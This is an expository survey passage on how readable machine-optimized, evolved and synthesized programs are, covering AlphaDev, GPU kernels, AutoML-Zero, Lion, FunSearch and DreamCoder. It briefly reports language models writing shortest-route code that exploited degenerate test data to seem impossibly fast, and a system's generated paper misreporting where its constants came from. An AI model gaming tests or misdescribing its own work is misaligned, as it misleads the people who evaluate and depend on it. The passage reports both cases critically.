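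*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two programs for sorting three numbers that are shorter than 17 instructions, the length Mankowitz and colleagues had stated was the minimum. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, and the other has 15 and uses a lookup table with no jumps. Neri also wrote the ordinary three-step method in simple C++. Recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions, yet it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program. Justine's own sorting function ran about 7% faster without the special routines for short lists. In these tests, at least, the programs that were easier to understand were also faster.

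Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, generated all the shortest programs of this type for sorting three numbers on an ordinary laptop. They explained one of them by recognizing its first eight instructions as two standard compare-and-swap steps and writing out formulas for what the last three compute. They also proved that a program for four numbers needs at least 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores, and AlphaDev's has exactly 20.

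People could also modify the C++ version. In *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, Ashouri (2024) proposed changing how the two helpers treat equal values, which would remove one instruction from the compiled code for sorting three numbers. Klauser closed the proposal six months later, but Ashouri evidently understood the code well enough to suggest an improvement.

### GPU code written by language models

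Much recent work on automatic optimization concerns GPU kernels, the functions that run on graphics processors and do most of the computing for AI systems and scientific simulations. *K-Search* (2026), for example, scores incorrect kernels at zero and correct ones in proportion to their speed, with no credit for readability.

These programs are often more complex than a sorting routine. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models to convert 30 standard numerical programs from C into fast GPU code. The models changed the algorithm in 19 of the solutions. Eight of these were for adi, a simulation that updates a grid of values over 239 time steps and solves systems of equations at each one. Those eight programs skip almost all of the time steps.

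Zhang and colleagues worked out why this is valid. The grid can be written as a sum of sine waves, and each time step multiplies the size of each wave by a fixed factor g that differs between waves. The programs take one ordinary step and then multiply each wave by its own g²³⁸, which has the same effect as the other 238 steps. Researchers already knew this method for simpler simulations, but Zhang and colleagues found no earlier use of it for this kind. The code has no loop over time, but a reader who knows the mathematics can follow the explanation quickly.

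The researchers relied heavily on language models to find out what the programs did. One model examined each program and the record of how an agent had written it, and identified 38 possible changes of algorithm. A second check found that only 18 were real changes that affected the tested inputs. The researchers found a nineteenth by hand.

Understanding the programs sometimes showed that their speed was misleading. In an earlier round, four models wrote shortest-route programs that appeared to run at 24 to 78 times the hardware's theoretical limit. The test networks contained so many zero-length links that every shortest distance was zero, and the programs exploited this. After the researchers switched to measured internet delays, no program for this task beat the limit.

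The programs also contained assumptions that a maintainer would need to know. Eighteen solutions split each number into parts using a fixed scale that suits inputs between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues did not count this as a defect because the task guaranteed that range, but an engineer who reused the code for larger numbers might get inaccurate results. Other problems would be hard to spot by reading the code. For example, one program passed the tests but froze on its 2.5-millionth call.

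Engineers can still help produce such code. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, found that kernels written by agents with expert direction outperformed those that agents developed on their own. This doesn't establish that experts could maintain the finished code. Zhang and colleagues didn't test engineers on that either, and they call it an "open question" how people will understand the models' new algorithms.

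### From a dozen instructions to thousands of lines

The programs for sorting, multiplication and the sign function were easier to study because readers knew from the start what the code was supposed to compute, and the programs were short enough to follow every value. Readers could mostly understand the code once they knew the right fact, such as that negating a nonzero number sets the carry flag, that writing to half a register clears the other half, or that B is at most C.

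A longer program could depend on hundreds of such facts. At one per 11 to 17 instructions, a program of 10,000 instructions would have roughly 600 to 900, and finding them at an hour each would take about four to five months. They would probably also be harder to find. In AlphaDev's program, the instructions that put B and C in order come just before the shortcut that relies on them. In a large program optimized as a whole, they could be thousands of lines away, and someone who changed them might not realize the shortcut existed.

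Checking every case by hand, as in the table for the sign function, also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Three numbers can be in 13 different orders, counting ties. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, six numbers have 4,683 orders and seven have 47,293. A computer can still test all of these.

Superoptimizers have mostly avoided the problem of legibility at scale because their searches cannot handle long programs. Massalin recommended using a superoptimizer on small sections of a program while keeping the structure that makes the program maintainable. A program with a thousand superoptimized pieces can still be legible if each piece has a clear description of what it computes and what it assumes. Code is harder to follow when an optimizer rearranges it across pieces, because the old descriptions may no longer match any of them.

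Many simple local changes can together have effects that people struggle to explain. Sasnauskas and colleagues optimized Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, by having Souper replace variables with constants wherever it could prove that their values never changed. The resulting program was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. The researchers thought this kind of change shouldn't reduce performance, and they could not explain the slowdown.

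## Evolved programs and the work of cleaning them up

Evolutionary search tends to leave behind instructions that do nothing, whereas a superoptimizer strips out every instruction that a program can do without. Anyone who wants to understand an evolved program therefore first has to find out which parts of it matter.

### How evolution leaves dead code behind

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved complete machine-learning algorithms from empty programs, using about 65 simple operations such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication. In each round, the system picks ten programs at random from a population of a few hundred and copies the one that classifies small images most accurately after training. It usually makes a random change to the copy, which may insert or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's arguments, or rewrite a whole function at random. The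 copy then replaces the oldest program in the population.

Many of these changes have no effect. If a new instruction writes a number to a memory address that no later instruction reads, the program's answers and score stay the same. Researchers in genetic programming, the field of evolving programs, call such instructions "introns", after the stretches that a cell cuts out of a gene's copy before making a protein. They use "bloat" to mean the growth of programs without a matching gain in score.

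Selection does not remove introns, the instructions that do nothing, because the score depends only on the program's answers. Introns can also help the search. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) deliberately allow them in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* because each mutation changes only one statement. A useful change often takes two statements, one to compute a value and one to use it, and the value does nothing until the second statement is added. Introns can also protect a program from harmful changes. If 14 of its 20 instructions do nothing, a random change to one instruction has a 70% chance of hitting one of those, so most of the program's offspring work as well as it did.

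In five search runs by Chen and colleagues, the share of redundant statements rose to about 70%. Real and colleagues made their search twice as likely to remove code as to insert it, to limit program growth. But they kept programs that gave the same answers with different code, because these might behave differently after further mutation.

A function evolved by Sasanka and Krommydas (2019), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic and Guided Discovery of Algorithms*, shows what the debris looks like. Their system accepts or rejects each candidate instead of scoring it. It produced a Python program that sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest number, appending it to a new list and removing it from the old one. This is the part that removes a number, with its machine-made variable names shortened:

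```python
def RemoveL(a0, a1):
    a2 = a0.copy()
    n1 = a1
    n2 = LastIndOf(a2, n1)
    n3 = a2.pop(n2)
    b1 = n2 < n3
    return a2
```

Nothing reads b1, so the comparison can go. After that, nothing reads n3 either, but deleting the line that sets it would break the function, because `pop` also takes the entry out of the list. Only the name n3 is unnecessary. With clearer names for the rest, the function becomes:

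```python
def remove_last(values, x):
    rest = values.copy()
    position = last_index(rest, x)
    rest.pop(position)
    return rest
```

Given the list 3, 8, 3, 5 and the number 3, both versions return 3, 8, 5.

Code can still be odd after such a cleanup. The helper LastIndOf finds the last position of a number by appending the position of every match to a copy of the list and returning the final entry. If there is no match, it returns the last number in the list as if that were a position, so a search for 5 in the list 4, 7, 9 returns 9. This never happens in the sorting program because it only searches for numbers that are in the list.

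### How Real and colleagues interpreted their best program

The best algorithm that Real and colleagues evolved was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a small neural network designed by people and tuned with the same computing effort. The algorithm's raw code has about 26 instructions and uses memory addresses such as s4 and m1 instead of named variables. The researchers called it "nontrivial to interpret" and worked through it in four steps.

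An automatic tool first traced which instructions could affect the final prediction and deleted the others, leaving 17. In one deleted chain of three instructions, the first computed a cosine, the second added it to a number, and the third overwrote the sum before anything had read it. The tool can delete such instructions safely because each one only writes to a single address, with no side effect like that of `pop`, which returns an item and also removes it from a list.

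Next, they looked for pieces of code that reappeared in independent searches, since a piece that evolves repeatedly is probably useful. They tested this by changing the task and running each search 30 times, along with 30 control runs on the original task.

| Change to the task | Code that reappeared | Runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise added inside the network | 8 | 0 |
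| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that shrinks over time | 30 | 3 |
| Ten classes of image instead of two | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 | 0 |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. People already used noise and shrinking learning rates for these purposes, but the evolved code could look unfamiliar. One program shrinks its learning rate by replacing it with its own arctangent at every step, so it goes from 0.37 to 0.354 to 0.341. A reader has to notice that the arctangent of a positive number is always smaller than the number. Real and colleagues could not explain why the programs for ten classes used the average weight.

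In the third step, Real and colleagues removed six interesting sections of their best program one at a time, retuning all the program's constants and measuring its accuracy again after each removal. They deleted the two sections whose removal made no significant difference and kept the other four. Accuracy fell by 4.11 percentage points without the section that adds up the weights from every training step, 1.46 without the one that multiplies two versions of the input together, 1.20 without the one that rescales the training steps to a standard length, and 0.16 without the one that adds noise to the input. Real and colleagues describe all four drops as large, but 0.16 points is not much more than the 0.10 by which the program's final accuracy varied between runs. This kind of test can also miss useful sections that compensate for each other, since removing either one alone may not lower accuracy.

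Finally, they inserted the four surviving sections into simpler algorithms and confirmed that the sections helped there too.

Knocking out code also removed instructions that affect the output. One of them replaced the prediction error with its sine, which is nearly the same number for small errors, and deleting it made no significant difference to accuracy. The cleaned program is therefore not exactly equivalent to the evolved one.

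Even the cleaned program contains traps for a maintainer. It trains with one set of weights and makes its final predictions with another, the sum of the weights from all the training steps. The prediction function finishes by loading the summed weights, and the learning function puts the ordinary ones back. This works because the test software alternates between the two functions during training and calls only the prediction function during testing. Like AlphaDev's sorting program, the code depends on an assumption that it doesn't state. If a maintainer called the prediction function twice in a row during training, the second prediction would use the wrong weights.

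Another problem appeared when Real and colleagues moved evolved programs to larger images. Some programs set the learning rate to the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the small search tasks. On larger inputs the length could be quite different, and accuracy could drop sharply. Someone had to read the code to find the responsible line and replace the length with a tunable constant. Real and colleagues describe this analysis as time-consuming.

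### Lion, from 21 statements to six

Chen and colleagues used a similar search to find an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They started from AdamW, a standard optimizer designed by people. The search produced a raw program of 21 statements. Eight have no effect on the result, including one that subtracts a variable from itself and one that takes the tangent of a constant. Automatic removal and some tidying cut the program to 12 statements, and further work by hand cut it to six. They named the result Lion.

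Let g be the current gradient, the direction in which the error increases fastest, and m a running average of past gradients. For each weight w, Lion computes

w ← w − η(sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where η is the learning rate and λ is a constant that pulls weights toward zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and only the direction varies.

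Some of the manual cleanup was ordinary algebra. Three statements together computed a number's sign by squaring the number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result. Another statement stored a hyperbolic cosine in a variable. The automatic tool kept this statement because the program returned the variable, but Chen and colleagues saw that the next training step would overwrite it before using it. They also deleted two functions that changed the numbers, after checking that the optimizer worked just as well without them.

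One simplification was only approximate. The 12-statement program updates its running average in two statements, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1. Chen and colleagues treat these as equivalent to one statement with a constant of about 0.99, the product of the rounded values, but the product of the raw program's exact constants is 0.998. The evolved program therefore gives each new gradient a weight of about 0.2% in the running average, while Lion gives it 1%. Lion is best seen as a new program that people derived from the evolved one, so it needed its own tests, and Chen and colleagues ran many on image recognition, image generation and language models.

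A programmer can now explain what Lion does in a few sentences and modify it easily, but explaining why it works well is harder. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds a kind of noise that helps a network cope with new data. They cite an image model that made more errors on its training data with Lion than with AdamW but was 2 points more accurate on new images.

People also can't tell from reading the rule where it will help. Chen and colleagues found that Lion had no statistically significant advantage over AdamW on some large image and language datasets. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, calls Lion compact and interpretable but warns that rules found on small tasks need careful validation before people use them to train large language models. Each test during the search took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and Chen and colleagues say the real tasks can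 be more than 10,000 times larger.

### When a language model makes the changes

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the evolutionary cycle but replace random edits with a language model, which reads earlier programs and writes a new version. People usually write the starting code, and the model continues in that style, with meaningful names and familiar structures. The model can also change many lines at once, so the search depends less on keeping unused statements as intermediate steps.

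Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension with no three on a line. They hand-wrote the code that builds the set and used the language model to evolve only a short function that sets the order in which points are tried. FunSearch also favors shorter programs when results are the same, which helps limit bloat.

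In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points; the largest previously known had 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues studied the evolved function and turned it into an explicit construction that a mathematician can follow. In a related search, they noticed from the code that a solution treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only for solutions with that symmetry and improved their results again. Reading the code helped, although the functions were short and the readers were experts on the problem.

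Language models can still leave behind code that does nothing. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEVO*, present a system that evolves an algorithm with a language model and then writes a scientific paper to explain it. One of its algorithms helps to correct errors in quantum computers. It takes a standard list of possible errors, each with a weight that reflects how likely it is, and multiplies the weight by

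- 1.5 if the error is near the boundary of the device,
- 1.0 if it is in the interior,
- 1.2 if it could affect the stored data,
- 1.3 if it is isolated.

The method has three scaling factors, though Zhao and colleagues count four by including multiplication by 1.0, which changes nothing. They call the method "fully human-interpretable", and anyone can read the rule and predict its effect on a weight. In tests on data from Google's quantum hardware, it reduced the error rate by 0.4% to 1.3%.

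The explanation of why it works is less well supported. The system's writing stage searched the literature for physical causes that would fit the factors, which Zhao and colleagues call "post-hoc rationalization". They measured how much each factor contributes, but this doesn't show that the proposed causes are correct. A machine-written explanation can also be wrong about where the program came from. According to the generated paper, the constants came from varying each one on a validation set, but Zhao and colleagues say that the evolutionary search found them.

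### Understanding the program and understanding its output

An evolved program and the object it produces can differ greatly in legibility. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of 16 numbers) with 48 multiplications. The program it evolved is an optimizer that adjusts a large table of coefficients until they describe a correct method. A programmer could understand every line of this optimizer without learning why the coefficients work. Mathematicians can also study the coefficients without looking at the optimizer.

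Strassen's method for 2×2 matrices, published in 1969, is a small example of such a table. The usual method takes eight multiplications, and Strassen's takes seven. Two of his seven products are

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

and their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top right entry of the answer. Using Strassen's method twice, once on blocks and once inside them, multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

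AlphaEvolve's table saves one more multiplication. Each of its 48 products has 16 coefficients for the first matrix, 16 for the second and 16 for the answer, or 2,304 in all. Many are complex numbers. A computer can easily check that the table is correct, but a reader sees little structure in the numbers.

Zhao and colleagues contrast their system with this result, which they describe as a set of coefficients "whose optimality no human can explain". They also call AlphaEvolve's improvement to data-center scheduling a black box, which is wrong, since the scheduling rule is the seven-line function that a programmer can understand in minutes.

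The claim about the coefficients needs more care. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) found a good deal of structure in the table. They used the fact that multiplying the first matrix by some matrix V and the second by V's inverse leaves their product unchanged, because V and its inverse cancel. Such changes turn one valid table into another. The few that only reorder the 48 products are the table's symmetries.

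A July 2026 revision of the paper describes a group of 32 such symmetries. Applying them to one product generates 32 of the 48 products, and applying them to another generates the remaining 16, each twice. The 32 symmetries can all be built from four basic ones, so the whole table follows from two products and four symmetries. Writing these out takes 288 numbers, an eighth of the original 2,304.

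This description also helped people change the table. Dumas and colleagues wanted a version without complex numbers. They only had to check a proposed change on the two starting products and the four basic symmetries, and they found one that works. The new version uses only fractions, so it suits ordinary arithmetic.

Other researchers have since improved on it. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a more numerically accurate version. Code translated directly from Dumas and colleagues' table needs 1,216 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants, besides the 48 main multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the 1,216 operations to 204.

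People can therefore explain how the coefficients fit together and change them correctly, but they cannot yet explain why a table with these symmetries exists. Dumas and colleagues write that the structural origins of such symmetries "remain unclear". The same is true of several methods that people found, so the machine search is not the only source of the difficulty.

The claim by Zhao and colleagues also uses the word "optimality", but 48 multiplications is not known to be the minimum. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, 47 are enough. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, studied a version of the table with fractions and proved that any shorter method, even one with complex numbers, must replace at least 13 of its 48 products. A small repair therefore cannot shorten the table, but a quite different method might still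 use 47.

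## How a synthesizer invents its own library functions

A library-learning system picks whichever function makes its programs shortest and labels it with a number, whereas programmers usually turn a formula they notice repeating into a named function that stands for an idea.

### The compression objective

Suppose a system has solved n tasks with the programs p₁ to pₙ. It looks for the function f that minimizes

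|f| + |p₁ rewritten with f| + … + |pₙ rewritten with f|

where the bars stand for length. The first term is the cost of defining f. Without it, the system could move a whole program into the library and count that as a saving. If the minimum is less than the combined length of the original programs, the system adds f to the library and searches again through the shortened programs, so later functions can call earlier ones.

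*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three small programs. The table shows them in ordinary notation, where map applies a calculation to every item x in the list xs. Each number, variable and operation counts as one symbol, and parentheses don't count. The new function is u(a, b) = 3 + a × b.

| Original program | Symbols | Rewritten with u | Symbols |
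|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | u(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| map(3 + 4 × (3 + x), xs) | 9 | map(u(4, 3 + x), xs) | 7 |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × u(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |
| Total | 25 | | 19 |

The body of u takes five symbols, which brings the new total to 24, one fewer than before. Adding the function v(a) = 2 + a instead would raise the total to 26, because its body takes three symbols and it would save only one symbol each in replacing 2 + 4 and 2 + 1.

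In general, a function with s symbols besides its inputs and k inputs that each appear once saves n(s − 1) − (s + k) symbols if it replaces code in n places. That is 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 for u and 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 for v, which would need four uses to save anything. The formula doesn't measure whether a function is meaningful to people, so the system chooses u, "multiply two numbers and add three", which just happens to recur in these three programs, over v, "add two", which people have words for.

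### How DreamCoder and Stitch find functions

DreamCoder repeats a three-phase cycle. In the first phase, it searches for programs that solve its tasks. A neural network estimates which functions are likely to help with each task, and the system tries the most probable programs first. It keeps up to five solutions per task.

In the second phase, DreamCoder looks for functions that would shorten those solutions. This is difficult because programs can share structure without sharing any sizable piece of text. Ellis and colleagues give the example of one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Each contains its own loop, with the arithmetic inside. DreamCoder rewrites both programs in equivalent ways until the loop and the arithmetic are separate, then stores the loop as a function, which programmers call map. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to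 rewrite the programs in this example, too many to list, but DreamCoder can represent them all in a structure with a million nodes, which it builds in minutes.

In the third phase, DreamCoder trains the neural network on the tasks it has solved and on random programs made from the enlarged library. The next search starts with better functions and better predictions of when to use them. On 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder built a library of about 20 functions. It learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest item, and used that to build one that picks out an item by rank. After six cycles, it could find a sorting program in less than ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the same program in the starting vocabulary would take more than 10⁷² years.

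The rewriting phase takes a great deal of computation as programs grow. No known method for choosing the best function is fast in every case. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* that even a simplified version of the problem, in which programs are flat lists of symbols, is NP-complete.

Stitch, a tool from Bowers and colleagues, avoids most of the rewriting. It builds a candidate function from the top down, starting with a gap that matches any code and filling it in step by step. The partial function 3 + ? matches four places in the three programs above, and 3 + ? × ? matches three of them. Filling a gap never adds matches, so Stitch can calculate the most a partial function could save before completing it. If it has already found a function that saves ten symbols, it can drop 2 + ? immediately, because the two pieces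 of code it matches contain only six symbols in total.

On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast, and its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well. It also handled collections of 250 longer programs, on which DreamCoder found no functions after hours of computing. But in its basic form, Stitch compares code only as written, so it would not detect that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, and it would miss map in the example above. Bowers and colleagues recovered many such functions by rewriting the programs slightly before running Stitch on them.

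### Tracing the sorting program

*Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay et al., 2024) translates one of DreamCoder's sorting programs into Python. The version below keeps the three outer functions but replaces the smaller ones nested inside them with a more compact notation. The main function is f, and g1 and g2 come from the library.

```python
def g2(a):
    return [b for b in a if len([c for c in a if b < c]) == 0][0]

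def g1(a):
    return lambda n: g2([b for b in a if len([c for c in a if b > c]) < n])

def f(a):
    return [g1(a)(i + 1) for i in range(len(a))]
```

The function at the bottom of the hierarchy, g2, returns the largest element of a list. Its code uses the Python expression `[b for b in a if ...]`, which keeps the items b of the list a that pass a test. For each item, g2 counts how many items in the list are larger. It keeps the items with a count of zero and returns the first of them. In the list [9, 2, 7, 1], no item is larger than 9, two are larger than 2, one is larger than 7 and three are larger than 1, so g2 returns 9.

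The function g1 takes a list and returns another function, marked by the word `lambda`, which takes a number n. The inner function counts the smaller items in the list for each item. It keeps the items with fewer than n smaller ones and passes them to g2. For [9, 2, 7, 1], the counts are 3, 1, 2 and 0. The main function f calls g1 with n = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| n | Items that g1 keeps | Largest of them, from g2 |
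|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 7, 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 9, 2, 7, 1 | 9 |

The right-hand column is the sorted list, which suggests that g1 returns the nth smallest element. This is correct because g1 keeps that element, which has at most n − 1 smaller ones, and drops anything larger, which has at least n smaller ones. The largest element left is therefore the nth smallest, even if some numbers in the list are equal.

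Tracing the program literally takes 94 comparisons of list items, 64 in g1 and 30 in g2. A reader who works out g2 first, and then notices that the counts in g1 don't depend on n, needs only 32. That is still a lot of work for a four-item list and a task every programmer knows.

It is also easy to get wrong. Ellis and colleagues describe g1 as returning the nth largest number, but if it did, the program would sort the list in descending order.

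Changing the program is harder than explaining it. Suppose a maintainer wants descending order and reverses the comparison `b > c` in g1. The function g1 now keeps the n largest items, but g2 still returns the largest of those, so the result is [9, 9, 9, 9]. Reversing `b < c` in g2 as well gives the right answer, [9, 7, 2, 1]. But g2 is a library function, so this change would break every other program that uses it to find the largest element. The safe solution is to leave g1 and g2 alone and reverse the finished list in f. A maintainer is more likely to think of this after understanding all three functions.

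Nazari and colleagues examined DreamCoder's solutions to 155 list-processing tasks by hand to test a tool that names functions automatically. They found three programs that did not do what the user had intended and eight that they could not explain.

### Why depth makes a library harder to read

A reader can't understand g1 without knowing what g2 does, or f without knowing what g1 does. Nazari and colleagues asked 18 students to explain four DreamCoder programs. They observed informally, but did not measure, that students who could not explain how a function used its helper often could not explain the functions higher in the call chain either.

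Libraries can be much deeper than this one. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) used DreamCoder to imitate a maze-running agent. One program reproduces 24 of the agent's moves with a single call to the library function f5, which relies on five more functions. The program examines three cells of the maze, labeled A, B and C here.

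| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| f5 | Checks whether cell B contains a given object, then calls f4 |
| f4 | Looks up cell A, then calls f3 |
| f3 | Checks whether A is empty and B passed its check, then calls f2 |
| f2 | Chooses the contents of cell C if both are true and a wall if not, then calls f1 |
| f1 | Looks up cell A again, then calls f0 |
| f0 | Turns left if A matches what f2 chose, and steps forward if not |

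In three of the four directions the agent can face, f5 checks for an empty cell, and the whole program is equivalent to one rule: turn left if A is a wall or if A, B and C are all empty, and otherwise step forward. A person could write this rule in two or three lines, but none of the functions f1 to f5 corresponds to a part of it that a person would name. For example, f4 only looks up a cell and passes the result on. The synthesizer set the boundaries between functions according to which code happened to recur in other programs.

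Another function in the same library, f10, calls seven earlier functions. If a reader has a 90% chance of understanding each of these eight functions correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of understanding all eight is 43%. A reader who has tested the seven earlier functions, or has descriptions of them they can trust, can avoid most of this risk.

A shallower library isn't necessarily easier to read. Eberhardinger and colleagues also tried a version of the system in which a language model wrote the programs. Its maze library lacked the deep hierarchy of DreamCoder's, but it had 27 functions compared with DreamCoder's 17, and many of them did similar things. The researchers suspect that the language model often wrote the same program in different ways, so the system extracted each variant separately.

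The library could also make programs worse. In the simple video game Space Invaders, the version with a language model used library functions even where the starting vocabulary offered a simpler solution. The same language model wrote simpler programs when it had no library.

### Whether short libraries match human concepts

The best evidence that compression finds meaningful functions comes from domains where people already know which functions are useful. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder 20 introductory programming tasks and a few basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 tasks and reinvented much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, including map. In another test, they gave it numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It learned 93% of them and built library functions for vector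 addition and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force.

These functions shorten many programs because the tasks have something in common. Gravity and electric force both weaken with the square of the distance, so one function works for both. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) applies the same reasoning to music, modeling the analysis of a chord sequence as a program and treating the functions that compress these programs as harmonic patterns. Across DreamCoder's domains, systems with deeper libraries tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79), so depth helps the search even though it makes the code harder to read.

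But the people who chose these tasks already had the concepts in mind. Functions that match the vocabulary of physics textbooks are bound to be useful for expressing laws taken from those textbooks. The maze program wasn't based on a textbook, and its functions are much harder to name.

Making code as short as possible can also make it unreadable. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites Perl golf, in which players write the shortest Perl program they can, with famously incomprehensible results. The paper's system, Librarian, has a language model rewrite groups of Python programs around a shared library. Among the rewrites that pass at least as many tests as the original, it picks the one that is most predictable to a second language model. Familiar-looking code scores well on this measure even if it is slightly longer.

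On sets of 30 solutions to programming contest problems, Librarian cut this kind of description length by 47% and the amount of code by 34%. About 38% of its library functions were used only once. A system that minimized only the number of symbols would never add such a function, since one use saves s − 1 symbols and the definition adds s + k. Programmers also write single-use functions, often to name a step, but some of Librarian's may be clutter.

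Hernandez Cano and colleagues directly compared people's choices of functions with a compression model's. Participants rebuilt patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining simple shapes, such as lines and triangles, using operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" and reuse it. About 30 people took part in each of two experiments.

In the first experiment, each of the 14 patterns built on an earlier one. In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four. The patterns in a group shared a hidden component, but the researchers arranged them so that neighboring patterns looked as different as possible. A model based on DreamCoder's principle chose the helpers that best compressed the patterns it had solved so far. The researchers then measured how well the helpers compressed the solutions to all the patterns, including later ones.

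In the first experiment, people and the compression model both did nearly as well as an ideal chooser that knew every pattern in advance. In the second, people again came close to the ideal, but the model did worse. People also outperformed a program-writing language model (GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting) in both experiments, although newer models might close that gap. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers partly by anticipating what they will need, whereas existing systems only compress what they have already processed.

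The comparison favors people somewhat, because the researchers pooled the helpers that participants created most often, which filters out individual mistakes. The researchers also did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so they have not shown that prediction would produce the same helpers. Participants never had to read each other's helpers, so the results concern which functions people find useful to make, which may not be the ones a stranger would understand most easily.

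People largely agreed on which helpers to save, at least when the patterns built on earlier ones. Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, report on 30 people who solved the same 14 patterns as in the first experiment. For four of the later patterns, between 81% and 94% of the people who made helpers saved the same one. People increasingly saved the finished pattern, as a very simple library-learning program also does. The length of the shortest solution did not predict how long people took, but the number of candidates a program had to search through did. This is another case in which length was a poor guide to human effort, though the experiment tested finding solutions rather than reading them.

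### How much reading a library saves

Even functions that match no familiar concept can reduce how much code people have to read. Bowers and colleagues had Stitch learn up to ten functions from programs that draw nuts and bolts, then used those functions to rewrite similar programs Stitch had not seen. Programs in this collection average 76 symbols, and the functions made the new ones 11.6 times shorter, which leaves six or seven symbols each. The gain was smallest for programs that build castles out of blocks, which became about 2.6 times shorter.

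These figures don't include the library, which a reader has to learn first. Whether learning it is worthwhile depends on how many programs the reader needs to understand. In the arithmetic example, someone who needs all three programs reads 24 symbols, including the definition of u, instead of 25. Someone who needs only the first program reads ten symbols, five in the program and five in u, instead of seven.

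The nuts and bolts library makes up for the effort of learning it much sooner. If its ten functions averaged 30 symbols each, a reader would have to learn 300 symbols but would then read about 69 fewer in every program, and would have read fewer overall by the fifth. This estimate assumes that the reader can work out what each function does and remember it several programs later, even though the functions are identified only by number.

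## Naming and documenting machine-invented functions

Since 2023, researchers have tried having language models write names and descriptions for library functions that a synthesizer identifies only by number.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes naming part of the synthesis loop. The system works much like DreamCoder, but a language model looks for programs alongside the conventional search, and Stitch extracts the functions. In a step called AutoDoc, a second language model then names and describes each new function before the next round.

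### How AutoDoc works

AutoDoc names and describes the functions one at a time. The prompt contains the library so far, the new function's code, and its input and output types. It also includes up to ten solved tasks that use the function, each with an English description. The model replies with a name and a short description, or with "null" if it finds no good name. Later prompts show the function under its new name.

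One test domain consists of edits to English words, such as replacing an initial vowel. Stitch found the expression `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))` in many solutions and stored it as fn_42. AutoDoc's model named it vowel_regex (a "regex", or regular expression, is a pattern for matching text). Because the code of fn_51 then contained `not vowel_regex`, the model could identify a test for consonants, and it named that function replace_consonant_with_substring.

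### What the names did for the model

Grand and colleagues added AutoDoc because unnamed functions made their language model worse at programming. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks the model solved over three runs without help from the conventional search.

| | Word edits | Questions about scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Library with numbered functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
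| Library with names and descriptions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |

The numbered functions lowered the average by 22.9, 2.9 and 11.1 points in the three domains. Grand and colleagues report the first drop as 30.6 points, but they compare the best runs for that figure and averages for the other two. Adding names recovered 9.7, 2.3 and 0 points. Even with names, the model solved fewer tasks in every domain than it did with no library. Results in the scene domain varied by eight to ten points between runs, so the 2.3-point gain there could easily be chance.

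The library was more useful when combined with the conventional search. The complete system solved 49.0% of the drawing tasks, compared with 37.8% for the same two kinds of search without a library. In the other domains, the difference was less than one percentage point.

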